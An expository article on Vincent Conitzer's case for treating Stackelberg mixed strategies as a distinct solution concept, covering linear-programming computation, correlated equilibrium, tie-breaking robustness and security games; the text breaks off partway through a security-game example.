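# Conitzer's case for treating Stackelberg mixed strategies as a solution concept of their own

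## The question Conitzer asks and the game he starts from

A Stackelberg mixed strategy is the best set of probabilities over actions for one player to commit to when a second player will learn those probabilities and then choose their own best reply. The idea comes from game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends on what the others do. Game theorists need a way to represent these situations and a solution concept, which is a rule for deciding which strategies or outcomes count as solving the game. The best-known solution concept is Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player could expect a higher payoff by switching alone.

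Theorists can sometimes reach the same answer either by applying one solution concept to a game or by altering the game and applying a different concept. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer 2016) asks whether the first approach still deserves separate study when the second is available. Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist then at Duke University, had put the question more bluntly in the title of a talk on 27 July 2014, "Should Stackelberg mixed strategies be considered a separate solution concept?" He was listed under that title in the programme of LOFT's *11th Conference on Logic and the Foundations of Game and Decision Theory* (2014), held in Bergen. The philosophy journal Synthese published the article in March 2016 (volume 193, issue 3, pages 689 to 703), in an issue of papers from the conference titled *Logic and the Foundations of Game and Decision Theory* (2016). The arXiv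 preprint is dated 21 May 2017, after the journal version.

### The example game

Conitzer starts from a game with two players, each with two actions. The table below gives the game in normal form. In each cell, the first number is the row player's payoff and the second is the column player's. The row player will be the leader, who commits first, and the column player will be the follower, who observes the commitment and then responds.

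| | Follower plays L | Follower plays R |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays U** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Leader plays D** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Suppose first that neither player can commit and both choose at the same time. The leader gets 1 from U and 0 from D if the follower plays L, and 3 from U and 2 from D if the follower plays R. U is therefore better for the leader by 1 whatever the follower does. A follower who knows these payoffs expects U and plays L, which gives the follower 1 instead of the 0 from R. The only Nash equilibrium is therefore (U, L), where each player gets 1.

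The leader would prefer the cell where D meets R, which is worth 2, but cannot reach it by promising to play D. If the follower believed the promise and chose R, the leader would gain another unit by switching back to U. The follower can foresee this and will choose L. A commitment in Stackelberg's sense is one that the leader cannot go back on and that the follower sees before moving. If the leader commits to D in this way, the follower gets 0 from L and 1 from R, so the follower picks R and the leader gets 2.

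Commitment also reduces what the follower needs to know. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014) use the same four pairs of payoffs, under other labels, in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*. They point out that a follower who observes the commitment can respond well without knowing the leader's payoffs. In simultaneous play, the follower has to work out what the leader wants.

So far the leader has committed to a single action, which game theorists call a pure strategy. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over actions. Let *q* be the probability that the leader commits to putting on D, with the remaining 1 − *q* on U. The follower then expects 1 − *q* from L and *q* from R, so R is the better reply whenever *q* is above one half. As long as the follower replies with R, the leader expects

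3(1 − *q*) + 2*q* = 3 − *q*.

This grows as *q* falls, so the leader should play D with probability just over one half, the least that keeps the follower playing R.

| What the leader does | Follower's reply | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves at the same time as the follower, and plays U | L | 1 | 1 |
| Commits to D | R | 2 | 1 |
| Commits to U with 0.49 and D with 0.51 | R | 2.49 | 0.51 |
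| Commits to U with 0.499 and D with 0.501 | R | 2.499 | 0.501 |
| Commits to U and D with 0.5 each | R, by a tie-break | 2.5 | 0.5 |

The two payoffs always add up to 3 when the follower plays R, so the follower loses whatever the leader gains by moving from D to the mixed commitments.

The last row needs a convention for ties. At exactly one half, the follower expects 0.5 from either reply, and if the follower chose L, the leader would get only 0.5. Without a rule for ties, the leader has no best commitment, because another one always gets slightly closer to 2.5. Conitzer and Korzhyk (2011), in *Commitment to Correlated Strategies*, work through the same game and explain that theorists usually let the follower break ties in the leader's favour so that an optimum exists. The resulting pair of strategies is a strong Stackelberg equilibrium. In the definition that Korzhyk and colleagues use,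 the follower has a rule that assigns a reply to every possible commitment. Each reply must be a best response, the rule must break ties in the leader's favour, and no other commitment may give the leader more under that rule. The convention helps the leader very little, because a leader who distrusts it can commit to playing D with probability 0.501 and lose only a thousandth of a unit.

### Why the equivalent tree is infinite

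Committing to a mixed strategy differs from tossing a coin to decide which action to commit to, because in the second case the follower sees the result of the toss before acting. If the leader draws U with probability 0.49 and D with probability 0.51, then openly commits to the result, the follower plays L after U, which gives the leader 1, and R after D, which gives the leader 2. The leader's expected payoff is 0.49 × 1 + 0.51 × 2 = 1.51, compared with 2.49 when the follower knows the probabilities but not the result of the draw. In general this procedure gives the leader 1 + *q*, which never exceeds 2, so the leader does at least as well by committing to D without a draw.

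The distinction affects how one draws the game as a tree. This tree, called the extensive form, shows who moves when and what each player knows when they move. Commitment to a pure strategy is easy to draw this way. The leader's two branches, U and D, each lead to a point where the follower chooses between L and R, and the four endpoints show the payoffs from the table. One solves the tree by working backwards from the endpoints. The follower would answer U with L and D with R, so the leader compares payoffs of 1 and 2 and picks D.

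No finite tree of this kind can represent mixed commitment. If the follower can tell the two branches apart, the follower knows the action, and the tree describes pure commitment. If the follower cannot tell them apart and has seen nothing else, the tree describes simultaneous play. Under mixed commitment, the follower knows the probabilities but not the action. The tree can represent this only if the leader's move is the choice of probabilities itself, with one branch for every value of *q* from 0 to 1. At the end of each branch, the follower chooses between L, which has an expected payoff of 1 − *q* for each player, and R, which has expected payoffs of 3 − *q* for the leader and *q* for the follower.

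This infinite tree has a subgame perfect equilibrium, which is a Nash equilibrium that remains one in every subgame, including those that play never reaches. Each value of *q* starts a subgame in which only the follower moves. The follower must choose L when *q* is below one half and R when it is above. At exactly one half either reply is a best response, but if the follower chose L there, even some of the time, the leader could again get arbitrarily close to 2.5 without reaching it, and no equilibrium would exist. So in the only subgame perfect equilibrium, the leader commits to one half and the follower answers with R. In this game, subgame perfection implies the tie-break that the direct definition has to stipulate.

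### Earlier uses of commitment

The German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg introduced the leader and the follower in 1934, in a book on markets with few sellers, translated into English as *Market Structure and Equilibrium* (2010). His standard case is a duopoly in which the two firms compete on quantity. Suppose that production costs nothing and the price is 12 minus the total quantity. If the firms choose at the same time, each produces 4 and earns 16. If one firm can fix its quantity first, it produces 6 and earns 18, while the other responds with 3 and earns 9. In a comment printed with the translation, Eric Maskin writes that the model anticipated subgame perfect equilibrium by many years.

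Von Stackelberg's firms commit to definite quantities. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern came nearer to mixed commitment in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), in their treatment of zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. They compared two versions of such a game, in which the players take turns being the one who moves first and whose choice is known to the other. With pure strategies, going first can be a disadvantage. When the players choose mixed strategies and the second mover learns only the probabilities, both versions have the same value. Von Neumann and Morgenstern used this value as the value of the original, simultaneous game, so they were already using leadership to solve a game that has no leader.

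Thomas Schelling made commitment a subject in its own right in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), which examines how a bargainer can gain by giving up freedom of action. Conitzer cites his suggestion that theorists who write commitment moves into a standard game have abstracted the issue away and are no longer really studying it. This only partly supports Conitzer's case, because Schelling wanted to know how people manage to bind themselves, and a payoff table with a designated leader omits that just as a game tree does.

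### The objection from parsimony

A separate solution concept may seem unnecessary, because the infinite tree represents mixed commitment correctly and subgame perfect equilibrium, which game theorists already have, picks out the right answer. Conitzer raises this objection himself, citing the principle that one should not multiply entities unnecessarily. He also reports his impression that most game theorists regard commitment to a pure strategy as a different game, not as a different way of solving the same game, and he finds that view reasonable.

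A payoff table does not record who leads. If the column player in the example could commit instead, the row player would still answer every commitment with U, so the column player could do no better than L, and each would get 1. The same table thus has one Stackelberg solution in which the row player gets 2.5 and another in which the row player gets 1, depending on who leads. The extensive form is meant to record such rules of play.

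Economists handle von Stackelberg's duopoly without trouble, although it too has a continuum of opening moves, since a firm may choose any quantity. The size of the tree is therefore not a sufficient answer either. Mixed commitment is peculiar because it turns a table with four cells into an infinite object that nobody can write out in full or store in a computer, and that no longer shows where it came from. With two actions, one can at least draw the leader's branches in order from U to D, but with three, the mixed strategies fill a triangle and have no natural order. In any case, the extensive form specifies only a set of moves, not which moves are close together. Conitzer grants that this loss of structure would not settle the matter by itself, because special families of games tend to have extra structure.

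Mehta describes the disagreement as one between economists and computer scientists in *Other Solution Concepts and Game Models*, a set of lecture slides that borrows mostly from Conitzer's presentations. The economist sees "just an extensive-form game, nothing new here", while the computer scientist sees a game of infinite size and concludes that representation matters. Computer scientists did call Stackelberg strategies a solution concept before the case for doing so had been made. Korzhyk and colleagues call strong Stackelberg equilibrium the typical solution concept for the defender-attacker games behind scheduling software for airport police. Conitzer's 2014 tutorial, *Computing Game-Theoretic Solutions*, lists Stackelberg mixed strategies alongside Nash equilibrium as a solution concept. But Conitzer had a hand in all three sources, and showing that computer scientists use the term this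 way does little to answer the charge that the concept is redundant.

### What Conitzer claims

Conitzer's thesis is narrower than the title of his conference talk might suggest. He fully accepts that a Stackelberg mixed strategy is a subgame perfect equilibrium strategy of the corresponding tree, and that solving the tree is "entirely correct". But he concludes that limiting oneself to this view "comes at too great a cost". His claim is about what theorists should study and in which form, and it applies only to this concept. He doubts that the general question has one answer for every solution concept and every purpose, although he thinks this case may carry lessons for others.

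Calling the mixed commitment a solution of the table assumes that the row player can commit to it. A row player who lacks that power should choose U. If she instead played U and D with equal probability in the example, a follower who expected U would choose L, and she would get 0.5 instead of 1.

Conitzer wants to keep the tree as well. He suggests that it may offer the easiest justification of Stackelberg mixed strategies in epistemic game theory, the branch that asks what players must believe about one another for a solution to make sense. He compares the two views to the well-known drawing that can be seen as a young woman or an old one, but not as both at once. A viewer who never switches misses much of the drawing. Similarly, he thinks a theorist who uses only the tree misses an efficient way to compute the strategy, as well as its connections to Nash equilibrium, correlated equilibrium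 and maximin strategies, which maximise the payoff a player can guarantee.

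## Computing the strategy directly, and the parallel with correlated equilibrium

To solve the infinite tree by computer, a theorist first has to make it finite. The obvious way is to keep only the mixed strategies whose probabilities are multiples of 1/*N*, for some whole number *N*. The theorist then works out the follower's reply to each and picks the strategy that gives the leader the highest utility. Conitzer counts these strategies by treating each unit of 1/*N* as a ball and each of the leader's *m* actions as a bin. There are C(*N* + *m* − 1, *m* − 1) ways to distribute the balls, where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*.

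In the example game, with two actions and *N* = 100, this leaves 101 candidates. With ten actions it leaves C(109, 9), or about 4.26 trillion, which would take a computer 49 days to check at a million per second. With twenty actions there would be more than a billion times as many as with ten. The number of candidates grows exponentially in the number of actions, *m*, as long as *N* rises with *m*. *N* has to rise because a grid with *N* smaller than *m* contains no strategy that uses every action.

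Even then, the answer may be only approximate. On a grid of thirds, the smallest probability on D that makes the follower choose R is two thirds, which gives the leader 2.33 instead of 2.5. A finer grid comes closer, but the leader needs precision near the optimum because her payoff drops abruptly from 2.5 to about 0.5 when the follower switches to L.

### One linear program for each reply

These jumps occur only where the follower changes his reply. The leader's mixed strategies therefore fall into regions, one for each follower action that is ever a best response, and within each region her payoff is linear in her probabilities. Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm, in *Computing the Optimal Strategy to Commit to* (2006), and Bernhard von Stengel and Shmuel Zamir, in *Leadership Games with Convex Strategy Sets* (2010), used this to compute the best commitment exactly. They find the leader's best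 strategy in each region, then choose the one with the highest payoff.

Each of these smaller problems is a linear program, which means maximising a linear quantity under linear constraints. Let *a*(*i*, *j*) be the leader's payoff and *b*(*i*, *j*) the follower's when the leader plays *i* and the follower plays *j*, and let *x*ᵢ be the probability that the leader puts on *i*. To find the best way of inducing a particular reply *t*,

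maximise Σᵢ *x*ᵢ *a*(*i*, *t*)

subject to

Σᵢ *x*ᵢ (*b*(*i*, *t*) − *b*(*i*, *j*)) ≥ 0 for every follower action *j*,

Σᵢ *x*ᵢ = 1, and *x*ᵢ ≥ 0 for every *i*.

The first line is the leader's expected utility if the follower replies with *t*. The first constraint makes *t* a best response, with ties allowed, and the last line makes the *x*ᵢ a probability distribution. The example game needs two such programs. With *q* again as the probability on D, they reduce to the following.

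| Reply to induce | Leader maximises | Condition for that reply | Best *q* | Leader's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 3 − *q* | *q* ≥ 1/2 | 1/2 | 2.5 |
| L | 1 − *q* | *q* ≤ 1/2 | 0 | 1 |

The leader keeps the first result and plays U and D with probability one half each. If no mixed strategy makes a particular reply optimal, the program for that reply has no solution and the leader ignores it. This cannot happen for every reply, because the follower always has at least one best response.

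In a game with ten actions on each side, solving ten linear programs replaces checking trillions of grid points. Each program has ten unknown probabilities and nine comparisons between follower actions. Leonid Khachiyan proved in 1979 that a computer can solve linear programs in polynomial time, meaning the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. Computer scientists generally count a problem as tractable if it has a polynomial-time algorithm.

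### Why finding a Nash equilibrium is harder

Nobody has found such an algorithm for computing a Nash equilibrium from the same table. Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has at least one equilibrium in mixed strategies, but the theorem does not provide an efficient way to find one, as *FIXP-Completeness in Second-Price Auctions* (2026) notes. Conitzer (2012) explains in *Computing Game-Theoretic Solutions and Applications to Security* that the hard part is finding which actions each player uses with positive probability. Once those are known, the probabilities are easy to compute. Ten actions form 1,023 non-empty sets, so a ten-by-ten game has over a million pairs to consider. The Stackelberg problem has only ten cases, because a follower who has seen the commitment never needs to mix.

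Finding one Nash equilibrium of a two-player game is PPAD-complete. Christos Papadimitriou introduced PPAD in 1994 as a class of search problems that always have a solution, though it may be hard to find. Its model problem, End-of-Line, uses a vast network in which each point has at most one arrow leading in and one leading out, and a short procedure computes the next and previous points. Given a point where a path begins, the task is to find another point where some path begins or ends. Such a point must exist because the network is finite and the path cannot loop back on itself. But following the path to its end may take exponentially many steps.

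A PPAD-complete problem is in PPAD and is at least as hard as every other problem in the class. In 2009, Xi Chen, Xiaotie Deng and Shang-Hua Teng published a proof that finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete even with two players, building on work by Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Papadimitriou. A polynomial-time algorithm for the two-player problem would therefore make every problem in PPAD solvable in polynomial time, and nobody has proved that no such algorithm exists.

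The question was still open in December 2026, after a year in which AI systems had settled several old problems in the theory of computation. *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (Li and Li, 2026) gives a polynomial-time approximation method for games with payoffs between 0 and 1. It finds strategies from which neither player could gain more than about 0.31 by switching. That is a large error, whereas linear programming computes Stackelberg strategies exactly.

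OpenAI's refutation of the exponential time hypothesis this October does not directly undermine the comparison. The hypothesis was a conjecture about how long any algorithm must take to solve a standard logic problem, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players*, point out that the new algorithms save too little time to directly contradict the corresponding conjecture about PPAD. There is also some reason to think PPAD problems are hard. Batziou, Hollender and colleagues (2026), in *No Polynomial-Time Algorithm For Tarski Fixed Points Unless Cryptographic Assumptions Fail*, survey a decade of proofs that PPAD problems are hard if various cryptographic assumptions hold.

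A Stackelberg strategy is the best available to the leader, so computing one is more comparable to finding the Nash equilibrium with the highest payoff for the row player than to finding any one equilibrium. Finding that best equilibrium is NP-hard, and Conitzer adds that even approximating its payoff is intractable unless P equals NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. P versus NP was still open on 3 December 2026, according to Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026).

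But the advantage of Stackelberg strategies depends on the leader knowing the follower's payoffs. Conitzer and Sandholm proved in 2006 that the problem becomes NP-hard when the follower may be one of several types with different payoffs, and the leader knows only how likely each type is. The method of solving one program per reply then requires one program for each combination of the types' replies, and ten types with ten actions each give ten billion combinations. Joshua Letchford, Conitzer and Kamesh Munagala showed in 2009 that the leader's best payoff is also hard to approximate in this setting, unless P equals NP. Specialised search algorithms still work reasonably well in practice, and one of them is the basis for security scheduling at Los Angeles airport. But Conitzer's polynomial-time argument does not cover these cases, which are the ones that matter in applications.

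### Correlated equilibrium as a set of inequalities

Linear programming also links Stackelberg strategies to correlated equilibrium, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. Suppose a mediator draws a pair of actions from a distribution that both players know, and tells each player only their own action. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if each player does best by playing the action they are told, assuming the other does too.

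Mehta gives the example of Alice and Bob, who can each choose football or shopping. They get nothing unless they choose the same outing, in which case whoever prefers it gets 2 and the other gets 1. If a coin toss decides for both, each gets 1.5 on average. Neither gains by ignoring the result, because going alone is worth nothing.

Let *p*(*i*, *j*) be the probability that the mediator draws the pair (*i*, *j*). The correlated equilibria of a table are the distributions that satisfy two families of inequalities:

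Σⱼ *p*(*i*, *j*) (*a*(*i*, *j*) − *a*(*i′*, *j*)) ≥ 0 for all row actions *i* and *i′*,

Σᵢ *p*(*i*, *j*) (*b*(*i*, *j*) − *b*(*i*, *j′*)) ≥ 0 for all column actions *j* and *j′*.

The first family of constraints ensures that a row player told to play *i* gains nothing by playing *i′* instead, and the second does the same for the column player. A player should weigh the other's possible actions by their probabilities given the recommendation, which requires dividing by the probability of receiving it. That divisor is the same on both sides of the comparison, so it cancels and leaves the constraints linear. A computer can therefore find a correlated equilibrium of a game given as a payoff table, or the best one for a given player, in polynomial time.

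In the example game, U always gives the row player a higher payoff than D, so the mediator can never recommend D and therefore can't recommend R either. The inequalities leave only one correlated equilibrium, the Nash equilibrium (U, L), which gives each player a payoff of 1.

### Merging the programs

Conitzer and Korzhyk combined the separate Stackelberg programs into one. They gave each program its own copy of the leader's probabilities, writing *p*(*i*, *j*) for the probability on *i* in the program for reply *j*, and let all the copies together add up to 1. The merged program is to

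maximise Σᵢ Σⱼ *p*(*i*, *j*) *a*(*i*, *j*)

subject to the second family of inequalities above, with the *p*(*i*, *j*) non-negative and adding up to 1. Its constraints are those of correlated equilibrium with the leader's half removed.

One can read this as a stronger kind of commitment. The leader commits to a distribution over pairs of actions, draws a pair, tells the follower his part and carries out her own. The follower must be willing to play his part, but the leader needs no incentive to play hers because she has already committed to it.

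With two players, this extra power does not increase the leader's payoff. Whenever she recommends *j*, the probabilities of her own actions, conditional on that recommendation, satisfy the constraints of the original program for *j*, so she cannot expect more than that program's best value. Her overall payoff is an average of these amounts, so it cannot exceed the highest value among the programs. She therefore loses nothing by always sending the recommendation that goes with the best program, which amounts to committing to an ordinary mixed strategy. In the example, recommending L with probability *w* gives her at most *w* + 2.5(1 − *w*), so she should set *w* to zero. With three or more players the argument fails, and the best commitment may require correlation between the followers' actions.

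Adding the leader's inequalities back to the merged program turns it into the problem of finding the best correlated equilibrium for the leader. Extra constraints can never raise the maximum, so the best commitment gives her at least as much as any correlated equilibrium. In the example, she gets 2.5 by committing and 1 in the best correlated equilibrium. The two payoffs can also be equal. In Alice and Bob's game, Alice gets 2 whether she commits to her favourite outing or they play a correlated equilibrium that always selects it.

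### The argument from analogy

Conitzer also uses correlated equilibrium as a precedent. It can be defined as a Nash equilibrium of a game with added private signals, so it doesn't require a new solution concept. If parsimony ruled out Stackelberg mixed strategies as a separate concept, it would rule out correlated equilibrium too. Game theorists still treat correlated equilibrium as a concept of its own, and the economist Roger Myerson reportedly said that intelligent life on most planets would have discovered it before Nash equilibrium.

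Correlated equilibrium is appealing partly because it has simple properties that are hard to see in the game with signals. In that game a strategy assigns an action to each signal, so a player with ten signals and ten actions has ten billion strategies. The inequalities that define correlated equilibrium make it unnecessary to list them, much as the programs for computing Stackelberg strategies make it unnecessary to build the infinite game tree. Conitzer is arguing for consistency between the two concepts, so his argument won't persuade someone who would gladly give up both.

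Conitzer concedes that commitment turns the table into a single new game, while two correlated equilibria may need two different signalling schemes. He is unsure how much this difference matters, and replies that one could give each player the signals from both schemes, drawn independently, and let the players ignore the signals they do not need. In the limit, a single universal scheme would cover every correlated equilibrium of interest. Finitely many sets of signals are enough for this, because the inequalities define a shape with finitely many corners, and every correlated equilibrium is a weighted average of those corners. The scheme only has to supply the signals for each corner, plus one public random number that determines which corner's signals the players follow.

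The merged program shows a more serious difference. In a correlated equilibrium, neither player can gain by switching actions in the original table, given what they know. In the example, though, the Stackelberg leader would still gain by switching to U once the follower had settled on R. The inequalities missing for the leader are the ones that would rule this out. Both concepts need something that the table leaves out, but a mediator only adds information, while commitment takes away a player's freedom to change her mind. A theorist could reasonably accept correlated equilibrium as a way of solving the same game and regard commitment as a change in its rules.

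### Whether the algorithm supports a concept or a representation

A critic can also accept every algorithm above and deny that any of them calls for a new solution concept. On this view, computation became fast because someone wrote the game as a table instead of a tree. Conitzer himself, in his 2012 survey, treats compact representation as a topic separate from solution concepts. In poker, his example, the table can be exponentially larger than the tree. Researchers avoid this with a more compact format called the sequence form, which still allows linear programming. They do not regard the result as a new solution concept, because they are computing the same maximin strategies.

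The critic can treat commitment the same way. A four-cell table with the note "the row player commits to a mixed strategy" is shorthand for the infinite tree, and the linear programs compute the tree's subgame perfect equilibrium.

Correlated equilibrium supports the critic here, because the difficulty of computing one depends on the format of the game, even though the solution concept stays the same. From a table, one can find a correlated equilibrium in polynomial time. For games written as trees, *Computing Normal-Form Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games is in PPAD* (2026) establishes only that the problem is no harder than finding a Nash equilibrium of a table. Conitzer can answer that difficulty also depends on the solution concept, since Nash equilibria and Stackelberg strategies differ in how hard they are to compute from the same table. But the critic will reply that these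 are solutions to two different games described by the same table.

Conitzer also writes that the extensive-form view "does little to lead us to an efficient algorithm". This is plausible, since the game tree has a node with infinitely many branches, but the history supports it less clearly. Von Stengel and Zamir describe commitment as converting the original game into a "leadership game", yet they proved the payoff comparison with correlated equilibrium before Conitzer and Korzhyk derived it from the merged program. Thinking of it as a different game did not stop them from finding the connection, although they also kept track of the original table's strategies and payoffs, which a bare tree does not show.

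The critic's shorthand consists of a table and a rule for picking strategies from it, and so does a solution concept applied to a table. Conitzer and the critic would therefore run the same programs on the same numbers. They would disagree only about whether "the row player commits" belongs to the description of the game or to the rule for solving it, and comparing running times can't settle that.

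## Whether the power to commit can leave the leader worse off

Commitment raises the leader's payoff from 1 to 2.5 in the example game, but it also reveals her strategy, which the follower could use against her. This danger looks greatest in a zero-sum game, where any gain for the follower is an equal loss for the leader.

### Zero-sum games

Let *u*(*x*, *y*) be the row player's expected payoff when she plays the mixed strategy *x* and the column player plays *y*. In a zero-sum game he gets −*u*(*x*, *y*). Von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 is the equation

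max over *x* of min over *y* of *u*(*x*, *y*) = min over *y* of max over *x* of *u*(*x*, *y*).

The left side is the most the row player can guarantee herself however her opponent replies, and a strategy that achieves it is a maximin strategy. The right side is the lowest payoff the column player can hold her to, which he does by playing a minimax strategy. The two sides are equal, and the number they share is the value of the game.

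A follower in such a game maximises his own payoff by minimising the leader's. If she commits to *x*, she therefore gets the minimum of *u*(*x*, *y*) over *y*, so her best commitment is by definition a maximin strategy. Ties don't matter, because replies that are worth the same to him are also worth the same to her.

In a two-player zero-sum game, (*x*, *y*) is a Nash equilibrium exactly when *x* is a maximin strategy and *y* is a minimax strategy. Suppose (*x*, *y*) is an equilibrium. Because *y* is a best response, the row player gets only what *x* guarantees, which is at most the value of the game. Because *x* is a best response, she gets the most she can get against *y*, which is at least the value. Her payoff is therefore exactly the value, so *x* is maximin and *y* is minimax. Conversely, if *x* is maximin and *y* is minimax, she gets the value and neither player can gain by switching.

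In Rock-Paper-Scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the value is 0.

| Leader commits to | Follower's best reply | Leader's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | Paper | −1 |
| Rock with probability 1/2, Paper and Scissors with 1/4 each | Paper | −1/4 |
| Each with probability 1/3 | Any | 0 |

In rock-paper-scissors, committing to Rock is a mistake, but a player loses nothing by announcing that she will choose each action with probability 1/3. The one exception Conitzer notes is against an opponent who always plays Scissors, where she would do better with Rock.

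Conitzer concludes that Stackelberg and Nash strategies extend von Neumann's solution for zero-sum games to other games in different ways, and that someone who sees only the game tree will take Nash equilibrium to be the only extension. The two differ in the example game, where U is both the maximin and the Nash strategy, but the leader commits to playing U and D with probability one half each. Agreement with von Neumann's solution in zero-sum games is only modest support for a solution concept, however, since Conitzer himself says that any concept without it would seem suspect.

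### The comparison with Nash payoffs

In other two-player games, commitment can help the leader, and it never hurts her if the follower breaks ties in her favour. Korzhyk and colleagues give a short proof. Suppose the leader commits to her strategy from any Nash equilibrium. In that equilibrium, the follower plays only best responses to her strategy, so her payoff is a weighted average of what those responses give her. After she commits, he chooses the best response that gives her the most, which is at least that average. Her optimal commitment is at least as good. The argument applies to every equilibrium, including the one she likes best.

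Von Stengel and Zamir dropped the assumption about ties in their 2010 article, which grew out of their 2004 research report, *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies*. They considered every subgame perfect equilibrium of the leader's tree, however the follower breaks ties. The leader's payoffs in these equilibria form an interval. The upper end is her payoff when the follower breaks ties in her favor, and the lower end is the highest payoff she can reach, or get arbitrarily close to, when the follower breaks every tie against her. The upper end is at least her highest Nash payoff, and the lower end is at least her lowest Nash payoff.

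The lower bound is harder to prove. A reply is inducible if some commitment makes it the follower's only best response. If no two replies always give him identical payoffs, every commitment has at least one inducible best response, because the regions where the other replies are best have no volume. Deleting those other replies therefore never reduces the payoff the follower can get. The smaller game has a Nash equilibrium, which is also an equilibrium of the original game. The leader's payoff in that equilibrium is an average over inducible replies. By shifting her strategy slightly, she can make the one that is best for her the follower's only best response, so she can secure at least that average or come as close to it as she likes.

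This result compares two sets of payoffs, so a leader who commits can still get less than in her favourite Nash equilibrium. Suppose she has only one action, and the follower has two replies that he values equally but that give her 0 and 1. Her possible payoffs run from 0 to 1 with or without commitment. In generic games, meaning almost all payoff tables, the range of payoffs she can get by committing shrinks to a single value. She can then do at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium, or come arbitrarily close to it, however the follower breaks ties.

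### The inspection game

An inspection game shows where the leader's gain can come from. An inspector decides whether to check on someone who can comply with a rule or cheat. The inspector's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Comply | Cheat |
|---|---|---|
| **Don't inspect** | 0, 0 | −10, 10 |
| **Inspect** | −1, 0 | −6, −90 |

When they move at the same time, neither can settle on a single action. If he complied for certain, she would not inspect, and then he would cheat. If she inspects with probability *p*, he expects 10(1 − *p*) − 90*p* = 10 − 100*p* from cheating and 0 from complying, which are equal when *p* is 1/10. If he cheats with probability *c*, she expects −10*c* if she doesn't inspect and −1 − 5*c* if she does, which are equal when *c* is 1/5. She therefore expects −2 in the only Nash equilibrium.

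If she commits to inspecting with probability 1/10, the same as in the simultaneous game, and he breaks the tie by complying, she gets −1/10. He has to cheat a fifth of the time in the simultaneous game to keep her willing to inspect, but a leader has already committed to it. Committing to inspect every time would also make him comply, but she would then get −1.

### When the follower is indifferent

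The inspector's gain from commitment depends on how the inspectee breaks a tie. When she inspects with probability 1/10, he is indifferent between cheating and complying, and if he cheats, she gets −9.6. In the example game, an indifferent follower who picks L likewise cuts the leader's payoff from 2.5 to 0.5.

In *Pure or Unstable*, Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026) call an optimal commitment unstable if the follower has another best response to it that gives the leader less. They prove that for almost all payoffs, the leader has exactly one optimal commitment, which is either pure and stable or mixed and unstable.

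The leader's possible commitments divide into regions, and the follower has the same best response throughout each one. The leader's payoff is linear within a region, so it is highest at a corner. If that corner is a mixed strategy, it must lie on the border with another region, where the follower has at least two best responses. These would give the leader equal payoffs only by coincidence. If she commits to a pure strategy, the follower is indifferent only if two of his payoffs against that strategy happen to be equal.

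The worked example has the same follower payoffs as Conitzer's game. If the leader's payoffs are *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* in the bottom row, the tie at one half is harmless only when *a* + *c* = *b* + *d*. In Conitzer's game the sums are 1 and 5, so the leader could lose half the difference, which is 2 units. Large losses are not unusual either. When the leader's payoffs are uniformly random between −*W* and *W*, the probability that the optimum is mixed and the wrong tie-break makes her lose at most *g* is no more than a constant times *g*/*W*. Zero-sum games are exceptions to the theorem, but they make up a vanishingly small share of all games.

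The result is compatible with the earlier theorem because von Stengel and Zamir established how much the leader can get, while Bulinski and colleagues examined the single strategy at which she would get the maximum. In the example, playing D with probability 0.5 does not guarantee her 2.5, but playing it with probability 0.501 gives her 2.499 against any follower who best-responds.

A tiny shift still leaves her exposed to a careless follower. If she plays D with probability 0.501, he loses only 0.002 by choosing L, which would leave her with 0.499. In *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria*, Gan, Han and colleagues (2023) work out how far she should move. They assume that the follower considers every reply whose payoff to him is less than δ below that of his best reply, and chooses the one that is worst for the leader. The commitment that maximises her payoff under this assumption, together with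 his reply, is a δ-robust Stackelberg equilibrium. In the example, R must be better for him than L by δ, so she plays D with probability (1 + δ)/2 and gets 2.5 − δ/2. Allowing for mistakes of up to 0.1 lowers her payoff by only 0.05.

In other games, the leader's loss depends on how strongly she can make the follower prefer a given action. Let Δ be the largest margin such that, for every follower action, some commitment makes that action better for the follower than all the others by at least that margin. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the leader loses at most δ/Δ whenever δ is smaller than Δ. She achieves this by adding to her optimal commitment, with weight δ/Δ, a commitment that makes the reply she wants better by Δ. Under the mixture, that reply is better by at least δ. In the example, Δ is 1, and mixing in D with weight δ gives exactly the probability above. If the follower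 may sacrifice slightly more than 1, the leader can no longer rule out L, and her payoff drops from 2 to 1, the amount her maximin strategy guarantees.

Gan and colleagues also proved that the robust optimum is NP-hard to compute or even approximate, unlike ordinary Stackelberg strategies, which are easy to compute. But the mixture just described requires solving only linear programs, so a leader can get most of the protection with little computation when δ is small.

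### Security games

Small shifts can fail to break a tie in games with special structure, including some behind Conitzer's applications. In a security game, a defender assigns resources such as patrols to targets, and an attacker chooses a target. The payoffs depend only on which target he attacks and whether a resource covers it, and coverage helps the defender and hurts the attacker. A resource may have to cover a set of targets together, called a schedule, such as an air marshal's outbound and return flights.

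*On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games* (Guo, Gan and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with one resource and two schedules. One schedule covers targets 1, 2 and 3, and the other covers target 4.

| Target | Attacker's payoff, covered / uncovered | Defender's payoff, covered / uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 / 1 | 1 / −1 |
| 2 | −2 / 2 | 100 / 0 |
| 3 | −3 / 3 | 2 / −2 |
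| 4 | −8 / 4 | 30 / −3 |

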